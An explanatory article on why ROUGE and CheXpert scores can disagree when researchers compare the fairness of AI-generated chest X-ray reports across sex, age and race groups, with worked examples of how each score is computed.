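# Why ROUGE and CheXpert scores can disagree about fairness in AI-generated medical text

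## Generated medical reports and how patient groups are compared

Researchers commonly score AI-generated chest X-ray reports in two ways. ROUGE measures how many words a report shares with a radiologist's own report, and CheXpert measures whether the two contain the same clinical findings. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied both scores to the same generated texts. ROUGE scores were higher for younger and Black patients, while CheXpert scores were mostly higher for older and White patients.

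### Writing a report and summarising one

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray dictates a report with two main parts. The findings describe what is visible in the image, normal and abnormal alike. The impression condenses the findings into the few points that the treating doctor needs, often with a likely cause. A short invented report looks like this:

> Findings: The heart is moderately enlarged. There is mild pulmonary edema and a small left pleural effusion. A central line ends in the superior vena cava. No pneumothorax.
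>
> Impression: Enlarged heart with mild edema, which suggests heart failure. Small left pleural effusion.

(Edema is fluid in the lung tissue, a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, a pneumothorax is air around the lung, and a central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein.)

AI systems can do either part of this writing. In report generation, the model receives the image and produces the text. It must both detect what is in the image and describe it in coherent, clinically accurate sentences (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*). In report summarisation, the model receives the findings as text and writes the impression. *CSTRL* (2025) treats this task as abstractive summarisation, in which the model composes new sentences instead of copying the most important ones from the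 findings. Chen and colleagues studied both tasks, using R2Gen, a model built for radiology reports, for generation and BART-large, a general pre-trained language model, for summarisation.

The mistakes differ too. A report generator may fail to detect the enlarged heart in the image at all. A summariser has the enlarged heart in its input, in plain words, so if the impression lacks it, the model has dropped something that the radiologist had already established. Commercial software that drafts impressions is already in wide use, according to Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*. (Some of them work for Rad AI, a company that sells such software.)

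### Why researchers use a reference report

The most direct way to judge a generated report is for a radiologist to read it next to the image. But test sets often hold thousands of images, and Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Reporting Practice Matters* that manual review does not scale. Researchers instead use a program to compute how closely the generated text agrees with a reference report, which is the text a clinician wrote for the same patient. For report generation, the reference is usually the radiologist's findings section, and for summarisation it is the radiologist's impression.

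This works only as well as one text can represent all the correct ones, and radiologists write differently. Some list every normal structure, while others mention only what is wrong. One writes "cardiomegaly" where another writes "enlarged cardiac silhouette". *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The radiologist wrote "Cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are stable and unremarkable." For the same image, PromptMRG, an earlier report generator, produced "Cardiomediastinal contours are normal." The two sentences share only the word "are", yet they mean the same thing apart from "stable", which compares the image with a previous one.

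Jeong and colleagues measured how much this freedom affects scores. They had a language model rewrite reference reports in up to twelve ways, for example by condensing the normal findings or naming the anatomy in finer detail, while keeping the clinical content. Thirteen radiologists checked a sample of 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged that only six pairs differed in a way that could change a patient's treatment. The rewriting still changed the scores, as well as the order in which nine report-generating models ranked. In one case, chosen to illustrate the effect, the team scored a generated report with GREEN, a method in which a language model counts matched findings and clinically significant errors. The generated report missed an old granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly described the lining of the lungs as normal. It scored 0.833 against the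 original reference and 0 against the rewritten one, which summed up the normal findings in a more general phrase.

Impressions leave even more room for judgment, since the writer has to decide what to omit. Phadke and colleagues asked clinicians to rate impressions of 200 CT scans of cancer patients. Independent radiologists who rated the same impressions for correctness agreed barely more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This suggests that an expert panel would not agree on one correct impression. It does not mean that the radiologists disagreed about basic facts, because nearly all the ratings were close to the top of a three-point scale, which by itself lowers alpha.

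The reference report can also be wrong. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Tanno and colleagues in which radiologists found 0.10 clinically significant errors per radiologist-written report and 0.29 per AI report. When a model correctly describes something that the radiologist overlooked, a comparison with the reference counts the correct description as a mistake.

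### Precision, recall and F1

Many scores of this kind count matches and express the result as precision, recall and F1. For example, the findings section of the invented report above, used here as the reference, lists four things as present: an enlarged heart, edema, a pleural effusion and a central line. A model given the same image might produce a report with three findings, of which edema and a pleural effusion match the reference and pneumonia does not.

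- Precision is the share of the generated findings that are in the reference: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the reference findings that the generated report contains: 2 of 4, or 0.50.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.57.

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot score high by doing well on only one. If it listed fourteen findings in every report, including the only four that were correct, recall would be 1, precision would be 4/14, and F1 would be 0.44.

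The same calculation can be done with words instead of findings, and either way every match counts equally. The model in the example lost as much recall for omitting the enlarged heart as for omitting the central line, although the treating doctor may not know about the enlarged heart and almost certainly knows about the central line.

### Sex, age and race in MIMIC-CXR

To compare patient groups, researchers need reports linked to facts about the patients. For chest X-rays, they mostly use MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, identified every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016 and collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. The dataset contains 377,110 images from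 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients. A study is one examination, usually with a front and a side view, and it has one report. Radiologists dictated the reports to voice-recognition software during ordinary work, so each reference report is one doctor's working document rather than a reading agreed on by a panel.

Johnson and colleagues removed patient details from the reports to protect privacy. Researchers who need a patient's sex, age or race have to link the dataset to MIMIC-IV, a database of clinical records from the same hospital.

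These records code sex as a single letter, and the sources do not fully agree on what it means. MIMIC's documentation for its patient table defines it as genotypical sex. *The edstays table*, MIMIC's documentation for emergency visits, defines it as the "administrative gender" in the hospital's system. Chen and colleagues describe it as self-reported.

Age means the patient's age in one particular year, and everyone over 89 is listed as 91. Researchers choose the cutoff between younger and older patients. Chen and colleagues compared patients under 65 with those 65 and over, whereas *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a cutoff of 60, so the two papers put a 62-year-old in different groups. The table where Chen and colleagues describe their data also swaps the percentages for the two age groups, since the older group is larger by count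 (55,902 against 46,336).

According to the documentation, race is self-reported in 33 categories, which researchers merge into a handful. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) describes one quick way to do this, grouping the entries by their first word. Chen and colleagues compared White patients (63.4% of their records) with Black patients (19.1%). Their race comparison excludes everyone else, about one record in six.

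These demographic labels are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Fan and colleagues could find sex and age for 94.6% of the patients in their version of MIMIC-CXR, but race for only 79.0%. They took race from hospital admissions, and the 12,692 patients without it had no admission record, so those patients are probably healthier on average. Recorded details can also be wrong or inconsistent. According to MIMIC's documentation, a patient's demographic details may change from one hospital stay to the next. Elsewhere, clerks have filled in race from a patient's surname or appearance, according to *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (2025). *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (2026) compared the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans with census data. Race and ethnicity were missing for 19.3%, and the two sources disagreed for another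 8.0%. Disagreement was rarest for White, Black and Asian patients, so comparing Black and White patients is more reliable than a comparison involving, say, Native American patients.

The patients in a test set can also differ from those in the training data. In the split that Fan and colleagues used, 73.8% of test patients were 60 or older, compared with 47.5% of training patients, and 74.5% were White, compared with 63.3%. Researchers compare groups on the test set, so patients under 60 and patients who are not White make up a smaller share of the comparison than of the whole dataset.

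### Fairness as equal quality

A report-writing system is fair, as the term is used here, if the text it generates is equally good for every group of patients. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) call this performance parity in *FairLLaVA*. To test for it, researchers generate reports for many patients, score each one against its reference, and compare the average scores of the groups. Because the result depends on the score they choose, a system can be fair by one score and unfair by another.

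Much research on fairness in language models looks for stereotyped wording, such as associating "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Bhosale and colleagues argue that such tests are of little use for radiology because the reports rarely contain even "he" or "she". A generated report can also omit a disease without containing any offensive or stereotyped words.

Another approach is to change only the patient's stated race in a prompt and see whether the output changes. For example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 tended to project higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Results across such studies are mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, covers work by Amin and colleagues, who found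 that GPT models simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the racial context, and by Ito and colleagues, who found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy across racial and ethnic groups.

When only a label is swapped, any difference in the output must come from the label or from chance. Differences in average report quality between Black and White patients are harder to interpret because the groups contain different people, with different X-rays, illnesses and report lengths, and any of these can affect a score. A gap can also appear when the input doesn't state a patient's race. R2Gen receives only images, but Bhosale and colleagues cite earlier work in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from radiology images with high accuracy, so a model could in principle detect race from the images alone. A gap between groups is a reason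 to look for a cause, but it does not identify the cause.

### What a missed enlarged heart can do

Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with two patients, a woman and a man, whose findings both included cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and edema. The model included both conditions in the woman's impression but left the enlarged heart out of the man's. Because this pair was chosen as an illustration, it doesn't show how often such omissions happen. An omission like this would matter because an enlarged heart can be a sign of heart failure, and a doctor who doesn't know about it may attribute the patient's breathlessness to something else or start treatment late.

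An omission in the impression is especially likely to go unnoticed because some readers read only the impression. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) surveyed some 1,250 French physicians about CT and MRI reports in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* While 60.3% usually read the whole report, 17.4% read only the conclusion, and 55.7% copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word into their own records, where the next doctor will find it. Only 7.4% of the physicians contacted replied, so the exact shares are uncertain. In a smaller survey on neuroradiology, *Decoding collaboration obstacles* (2026), 23 of 59 clinicians focused mainly on the impression.

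A radiologist is supposed to check a generated draft before it goes out, and in the neuroradiology survey 57 of the 59 clinicians always or usually looked at the images themselves. Each of these checks will catch some omissions and miss others, so a group whose drafts contain more omissions will, other things being equal, end up with more that nobody catches. Suppose a model fails to mention an enlarged heart for 10% of the men who have one and 5% of the women who have one. Among 1,000 such men and 1,000 such women, 100 of the men's drafts and 50 of the women's would be faulty, but a hospital that looked only at the overall rate of 7.5% could not detect the difference.

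## What ROUGE measures in a medical report

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) compares wording and uses no medical knowledge. If a generated impression leaves out an enlarged heart, it loses credit only for the missing words, which may be one word in thirty. ROUGE was built to score summaries, and Lin (2004) presented it in *ROUGE* as a substitute for human judges at the Document Understanding Conference, a US-sponsored evaluation of programs that summarise news. Even a simple manual evaluation there would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

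Radiology researchers later adopted ROUGE. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) counted 81 works that used a version called ROUGE-L and 90 that used BLEU, a related score. Both remain among the most common scores in the field, according to *RadEval* (2025), partly because they are easy to compute and need no medical annotation.

### How ROUGE and BLEU work

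ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. The general form, ROUGE-N, counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Lin defined it as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the generated text also contains:

> ROUGE-N = Σ min(R(g), C(g)) ÷ Σ R(g)

R(g) and C(g) count how often the n-gram g occurs in the reference and in the generated text, and both sums run over each distinct n-gram in the reference. Taking the smaller of the two numbers "clips" the count, so if the reference contains "effusion" once and the generated text contains it three times, ROUGE counts one match.

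Dividing the matches by the number of n-grams in the generated text gives precision instead of recall, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Researchers now often report F1, as do the worked examples below.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference has m words and the generated text has k words, then:

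> Recall = L ÷ m
>
> Precision = L ÷ k
>
> ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (recall + β² × precision)

The number β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. For the conference, Lin made β so large that only recall counted. With β = 1, the formula is ordinary F1.

Lin uses the reference "police killed the gunman" to show the benefit of accounting for word order. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it ("the gunman"), so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which contains three of the reference's four words for the first sentence and two for the second, so their scores are 0.75 and 0.50.

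BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It counts each n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference, usually calculates the share separately for lengths of one to four words, and combines these shares in a geometric mean. It then lowers the score of any text shorter than the reference, because a very short text could otherwise reach high precision by including only words likely to appear in the reference.

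Lin tested ROUGE against human judges, who had marked how much of a human-written summary each computer-written one covered. For 100-word summaries from 2002 that each covered one article, the systems' average ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores each had a correlation of 0.99 with the judges' averages. For 100-word summaries from 2001 that each covered several articles, the correlation for ROUGE-L was only 0.49 with one reference. Even the high correlations compare system averages, not scores for single texts. The judges also rated coverage and didn't check for contradictions, which can consist of one word in a radiology report. Lin's software can compare a text with several references and keep the best match, which makes some allowance for different correct wordings, but an X-ray in a dataset such as MIMIC-CXR has only one report.

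### A wrong report with a higher score

Suppose a radiologist wrote this reference:

> There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Mild cardiomegaly.

Two models produce these reports:

> A: There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. No cardiomegaly.
>
> B: The heart is slightly enlarged. No effusion or pneumothorax.

B is right. A denies the only abnormality in the X-ray.

All three texts have nine words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. A shares eight words with the reference: "there", "is", "no", "pleural", "effusion", "or", "pneumothorax" and "cardiomegaly". Its ROUGE-1 is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. It contains "no" twice, but the reference contains it once, so the second "no" earns nothing. Without clipping, A would have a perfect score. B shares only "is", "no", "effusion", "or" and "pneumothorax", which gives 5/9, or 0.56. It gets no credit for "heart", "slightly" or "enlarged",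 the words that carry its most important finding. (A comparison of clinical findings should put the two reports in the opposite order.)

The other versions of ROUGE do not help. The table gives their scores for A and B and for three more variations on the same reference. The scores are calculated without regard to punctuation or capital letters, and each report is treated as one sequence of words.

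| Generated report | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. No cardiomegaly. | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| B: The heart is slightly enlarged. No effusion or pneumothorax. | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| C: There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Severe cardiomegaly. | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| D: There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Mild cardiomegaly. The bones are intact. The mediastinum is normal. | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
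| E: Mild cardiomegaly. | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Word order can even lower a correct report's score. Swapping B's two sentences to match the order of the reference lowers its ROUGE-L from 5/9 to 4/9, because "is" now comes after "no effusion or pneumothorax" instead of before it. Lin's method for whole summaries, which matches sentence by sentence, would leave the score at 5/9, so the result can depend on which software a researcher uses.

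Removing common words such as "is" and "or" before counting, as Lin did in some of the tests, may not help, because standard lists of such words often include "no". Without "there", "is", "no" and "or", every remaining word of A is in the reference. A's ROUGE-1 stays at 0.89, while B's falls to 0.40.

The example is extreme because it is so short, but researchers describe the same two weaknesses with real reports. *RadSight* (2026) points out that n-gram scores treat all words equally, so they miss the effect of a negation and penalise "heart enlargement" when the reference uses "cardiomegaly". *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that overlap can stay high when a report confuses left with right.

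### Length and local style

Report D in the table repeats the reference exactly and adds two statements of normal findings. If both are true, D is correct and slightly fuller than the reference. But the extra words lower its precision, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.69, well below the 0.89 of the report that denies the enlarged heart.

*Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes a model that writes a sentence for each selected region of the chest. The model did well on several scores but noticeably worse than its competitors on ROUGE-L. According to the paper, this was because the model tended to describe more regions than the radiologist had. ROUGE-L did not take into account whether those extra sentences were correct.

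The recall version has the opposite problem, since adding text can never lower recall. This mattered less in Lin's tests because the summaries had set lengths, such as 10 or 100 words. Radiology reports have no set length, so a model that writes about the same amount for every patient will match the length of some patients' references better than others', which can affect a patient group's average score.

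Local style can affect scores too. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. The reports differed a good deal in style. Those from Taiwan, for example, were full of abbreviations such as "Rt" for "right", while those from the United States were longer and often had several subsections. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then inserted a few errors to imitate the output of a good but flawed model. The researchers scored each flawed report twice, once against the original and once against the error-free rewrite. Both references had the same clinical content, so the score should have stayed the same.

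BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs, was significantly higher against the rewritten reference at all six hospitals. Five of the six other scores, including some designed for radiology, were also significantly higher for the flawed reports against that reference. The exception was a method in which GPT-4 compares the two reports line by line. Banerjee and colleagues did not test ROUGE, but it counts the same kind of match as BLEU-2 and very likely behaves the same way. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-4 made each flawed report by changing a few lines of the rewritten reference and keeping the rest word for word, whereas a real model would have no reference to copy.

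Even capitalization can change a score. The 2023 paper on region-guided reports notes that, for two competing models, the reference reports had been converted to lower case, which raises BLEU. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the texts were prepared in the same way.

### Details that a list of findings leaves out

Because ROUGE counts every word, it also registers differences that a fixed list of findings can't. For example, scores that use CheXbert reduce a report to 14 observations, each marked positive, negative, uncertain or blank (*A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation*, 2025). A report usually contains more detail about a finding than that. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ten attributes on which two descriptions of the same finding can differ: whether it is normal or abnormal, the radiologist's certainty,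 location, side, extent, severity, appearance, size, diagnosis, and any change since an earlier examination.

For example, the invented report in the previous section contained the sentence "A central line ends in the superior vena cava." If a model instead writes "A central line ends in the right atrium," both reports mention a line, so a list with one entry for all devices shows agreement. The difference may matter to the treating doctor, because a line that reaches into the heart may need pulling back. It does lower the sentence's ROUGE-1 score, to 0.71.

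But ROUGE cannot distinguish this difference from a harmless one. "The tip of the central line is in the SVC" gives the correct position, using the usual abbreviation for the superior vena cava, but scores 0.42. ROUGE has the same problem with severity. In the table, Report C describes a mildly enlarged heart as severely enlarged and loses one matching word, as does Report A, which says the heart is not enlarged.

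ROUGE has its clearest advantage in measuring completeness. Report E consists only of "Mild cardiomegaly." This is the one abnormality, so a score that counted only abnormal findings would be perfect. The ROUGE-1 score is 0.36 because seven of the nine reference words are missing. That penalty is fair if the doctor ordered the X-ray to check for a pneumothorax, which the report does not mention. Corbière and colleagues' method counts leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" as a critical error when the purpose of the scan was to look for one. It does not penalise the omission of routine normal statements, because radiologists include or leave these out according to house style. Both kinds of omission lower a ROUGE score, and omitting a longer sentence lowers it more.

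### Stock phrases and template collapse

Most sentences in a typical chest X-ray report describe something normal, and radiologists tend to use the same phrases for it. A model can therefore get much of its ROUGE score without using the image. Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, using IU X-ray, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. They assembled one report from common normal sentences and used it for every patient. It got a ROUGE-L score of 0.357, while four published models that did use the images scored between 0.311 and 0.380.

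About 76% of the sentences in that dataset describe no abnormality, which explains much of the result. In one example, the radiologist reported an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs, with no pneumothorax or pleural effusion. A fixed report describing a normal heart and clear lungs still scored 0.676, because it shared sentence openings such as "The cardiac silhouette is" and had an identical last sentence. A fixed normal report tends to score higher for healthy patients than for sick ones, so two patient groups can have different average scores even if everyone receives the same text.

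Those models are now old, but newer ones can fail in much the same way. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that write reports for chest CT scans. They use the term "template collapse" for when a model writes fluent reports but uses a small set of generic texts for most patients. One model, CT-CHAT, gave the same normal report to 28.9% of the test cases, while the most common template among the radiologists' own reports accounted for 0.8%.

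The likely cause is training, which rewards a model for predicting the next word of a radiologist's report. Most findings are absent from any given scan, so when the signs of disease in the image are faint, the common normal phrase is usually the safer prediction. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits their results for rare diseases. They used a separate program to extract 18 findings from each report and calculated F1 on those. SAMF, the model with the highest ROUGE-L (0.388), had the lowest F1 (0.097) and detected none of the rarest quarter of findings.

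The paper's own system, CLarGen, detects findings in the scan, retrieves reports of similar cases, and gives both to a language model. Its ROUGE-L was only 0.298, but its F1 was 0.486. Comparing two versions of CLarGen is more informative than comparing it with other systems, because only the method of choosing similar cases changed. When CLarGen chose them by comparing the scan with the text of earlier reports, ROUGE-L was 0.347 and F1 was 0.446. When it also used the detected findings, ROUGE-L fell by about 0.05 and F1 rose by 0.04.

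A low ROUGE score doesn't indicate quality either. Reg2Rg, another of the models they tested, had the lowest ROUGE-L (0.245) and an F1 of only 0.185. A normal template can also do well on measures other than ROUGE. Corbière and colleagues counted clinically significant errors for 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models, and compared them with a fixed normal report. Most of the CT models made more of these errors than the template because they added so many findings that the reference did not support, while several of the chest X-ray models made fewer.

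### Words that disappear for one sex

Template collapse can also remove differences between patient groups. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (VLMs are vision-language models, which take images and produce text). They compared six decoding settings on a sex-balanced sample of 2,000 chest X-rays from ReXGradient, a public dataset with radiologists' reports.

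A decoding setting is a rule for choosing each next word from the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling draws a word at random, weighted by probability. A number called the temperature controls how random the draw is, and values below 1 favour probable words more strongly.

Parikh and colleagues developed Clinical Association Displacement (CAD) to see what happened to the vocabulary. It compares how strongly each word is associated with one sex in the radiologists' reports and in the generated reports. Suppose radiologists mention a pacemaker in 6% of men's reports and 2% of women's. If the model never mentions pacemakers, that association is gone, and the word counts as erased. If radiologists use a word equally often for both sexes but the model uses it mainly for women, the word has become newly associated with sex. A second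 measure, Weighted Association Erasure (WAE), combines the shifts for individual words into one measure of how much clinical information about the groups the generated reports have lost.

Greedy decoding had a ROUGE-1 of 0.34, but only 0.3% of its reports were unique, or about six different texts for 2,000 X-rays. It also lost 32 sex-associated terms. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowered ROUGE-1 to 0.26, but 97% of the reports were unique and only 4 terms disappeared. However, 45 other terms became newly associated with one sex. Random sampling produced more of these new associations at every statistical significance threshold the team tried.

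A developer who used ROUGE to choose between these two settings would pick the one that produces almost the same report for every patient. But sampling is not clearly better. Some of the 45 new associations could come from false findings that the model adds more often for one sex, and more varied reports can contain a wider range of errors.

The study covers sex but not age or race. No clinician checked whether the lost words mattered for patient care or whether the new ones were wrong. CAD compares groups rather than individual patients, so a model could mention pacemakers at the right rate for men and still assign them to the wrong men. The study also did not calculate CheXpert F1, so its results do not show that this score would have missed the erasure. CheXpert F1 might well have caught some of it, since six texts can hardly match the findings of 2,000 different patients, but a word that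 is not on the list of 14 observations could disappear without changing the score.

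## What a CheXpert score measures in a medical report

To calculate a CheXpert score, researchers run a program called a labeler on the generated report and the reference report. The labeler marks each of 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Researchers then compare the two sets of labels to calculate precision, recall and F1. "Cardiomegaly" and "the heart is enlarged" should count as the same finding, although they share no words, but this depends on whether the labeler recognises both phrases. The score also depends on how researchers turn the labels into a number.

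### Three things called CheXpert

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, introduced a dataset, several image classifiers and a report labeler, and researchers now use the name for all of them:

- The dataset consists of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital.
- The image classifiers are neural networks that take an X-ray as input and estimate how likely each of the 14 observations is.
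- The labeler is a set of hand-written rules that takes the text of a report as input. The team used it to label the X-rays in the dataset, so that the classifiers had something to learn from.

A CheXpert score uses only the labeler. Chen and colleagues, however, justify the score by writing that the metric has outperformed at least two of three radiologists in detecting four conditions. In Irvin and colleagues' paper, the best image classifier did this, on 500 X-rays for which five other radiologists had voted on the correct answers. It did better than all three radiologists at detecting an enlarged heart, edema and pleural effusion, and better than two at detecting consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). All three did better than the classifier at detecting atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). The classifier used only X-rays in this test, so the result isn't evidence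 that the labeler labels reports accurately.

The labeler was tested separately on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled by hand. Its F1, averaged over the observations, was 0.95 for detecting that a report mentioned an observation, 0.90 for detecting that the report denied it, and 0.77 for detecting uncertainty. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) later tested it on 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used. On an F1 that combined positive, negative and uncertain labels, the labeler averaged 0.743, while a radiologist whose labels were compared with a colleague's averaged 0.805.

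### How the labeler reads a report

The labeler first searches the report for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled to cover the different ways of referring to each observation. Irvin and colleagues designed the labeler for the impression section, but researchers who score generated findings sections apply it to longer, more detailed text.

Next, the labeler classifies each mention. It applies a set of rules for uncertainty, then rules for negation, then more rules for uncertainty, and the first rule that matches determines the label. For example, a negation rule for "exclude" would mark the pneumothorax in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as absent, but the uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude" comes first. The rules also take grammar into account, so the "no" in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" applies to both conditions. A mention that matches none of the rules counts as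 positive.

Finally, the labeler combines the mentions of each observation into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, even if another is negative. If no mention is positive, a single uncertain one makes the label uncertain. The label is negative if every mention is negative, and blank if the report never mentions the observation.

In an example from Irvin and colleagues, a radiologist described a "diffuse reticular pattern" that can occur with an atypical infection, and noted old rib fractures. The labeler marked lung opacity and fracture as positive and pneumonia as uncertain.

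The table lists the 14 labels. The percentages are the share of front-view X-rays in MIMIC-CXR with a positive label. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining* (Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures.

| Label | Meaning | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | No abnormality | 37.7% |
| Support Devices | Tubes, lines, pacemakers and the like | 28.5% |
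| Pleural Effusion | Fluid around the lung | 22.6% |
| Atelectasis | Partly collapsed lung | 19.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 19.7% |
| Lung Opacity | Area of lung that looks whiter than normal | 19.0% |
| Edema | Fluid in the lung tissue | 11.5% |
| Pneumonia | Lung infection | 6.5% |
| Pneumothorax | Air around the lung | 4.6% |
| Consolidation | Lung tissue filled with fluid or other material | 4.0% |
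| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Widening of the central part of the chest, including the heart | 3.0% |
| Lung Lesion | Nodule or mass | 2.6% |
| Fracture | Broken bone | 1.9% |
| Pleural Other | Other changes around the lung, such as a thickened lining | 0.8% |

The labeler makes No Finding, the most common label, positive when it has marked no abnormality as positive or uncertain. Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022), who adapted the labeler to Portuguese, write in *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* that devices do not count as abnormalities for this label. A patient with a pacemaker and clear lungs can therefore have positive labels for both Support Devices and No Finding.

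Some CheXpert labels overlap. One radiologist may call a white patch on the lung an opacity, while another calls it a consolidation or diagnoses pneumonia. CheXpert gives each term a different label, so two reasonable descriptions of the same patch may not match.

### How labels become a score

Each label has four possible values, but an ordinary F1 score uses only two, present and not present. Researchers usually count both blank and negative labels as not present, so a report that rules out a pneumothorax gets the same score as one that never mentions it.

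Uncertain labels can be counted as positive or negative, and for some observations they outnumber the positive labels. In the Stanford training data, 8.3% of examinations had an uncertain label for pneumonia and 2.4% had a positive one. For consolidation, the figures were 12.8% and 6.8%. No single rule for counting uncertain labels suits every observation. Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" mostly mean that it is likely. Both conditions are labeled uncertain when a report contains the very common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", but radiologists who reviewed such cases often decided that the patient had atelectasis and not consolidation.

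Researchers also have to choose how to average. They can pool the labels from all the reports and calculate one F1 (micro-F1), calculate F1 for each observation and average the results (macro-F1), or calculate F1 for each report and average over reports. Macro-F1 gives Pleural Other as much weight as Support Devices, although Pleural Other is far rarer.

Averaging F1 over reports raises a further problem when neither report in a pair has a positive label, because F1 is then zero divided by zero. The No Finding label prevents this for most normal X-rays, since two normal reports both have it. But many researchers score only some of the labels. Even with all 14, a report whose only finding is uncertain has no positive label if uncertain counts as not present. Researchers can score such a pair 0 or 1, or leave it out.

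Suppose a researcher leaves out No Finding and compares reports for these four patients:

| Patient | Radiologist's report | Generated report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleural effusion, enlarged heart | Pleural effusion, enlarged heart |
| 2 | Pleural effusion, pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
| 3 | Possible edema | Edema |
| 4 | Normal | Normal |

If uncertain counts as not present, the generated reports contain three correct findings and one false one (the edema), and they miss one (the pneumothorax). Pooled precision and recall are both 3/4, so micro-F1 is 0.75. The other methods give quite different results:

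| Method | Uncertain counts as not present | Uncertain counts as present |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels (micro-F1) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Average over the four findings that occur (macro-F1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average over reports, two normal reports score 0 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Average over reports, leave out two normal reports | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Average over reports, two normal reports score 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

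The same reports can thus score from 0.42 to 0.92. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* covers published studies that also differed in the labeler they used, whether they scored 14 labels or 5, and whether they reported micro- or macro-F1. For one system, CXR-RePaiR, the review lists both 0.540 and 0.274 as the F1 on MIMIC-CXR. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* is more explicit, reporting separate micro- and macro-F1 scores for 14 findings and for the five most common.

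Chen and colleagues do not state in their main text how they treated uncertain labels or averaged the scores, so their figures are hard to compare with those from other papers. Comparing patient groups within one paper is safer because the same scoring rules apply to every group. Even then, giving a pair of normal reports a score of 1 instead of 0 favors whichever group has more such pairs.

### The enlarged heart, with and without "the"

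In the previous section, the reference report was "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Mild cardiomegaly." Report A, which ruled out an enlarged heart, had a higher ROUGE-1 score than Report B, which correctly described one.

The reference has one positive label, Cardiomegaly. Report A has a negative label for Cardiomegaly and a positive one for No Finding, so its F1 is 0. Report B says "The heart is slightly enlarged". The labeler detects this mention because, according to Smit and colleagues, its list of phrases includes "the heart" and "heart size", but not "heart" on its own. The word "slightly" might have triggered an uncertainty rule, but the labeler very probably marks the mention as positive, since it gave a positive label to "heart size is slightly larger" in a real report. If so, Report B's F1 is 1.

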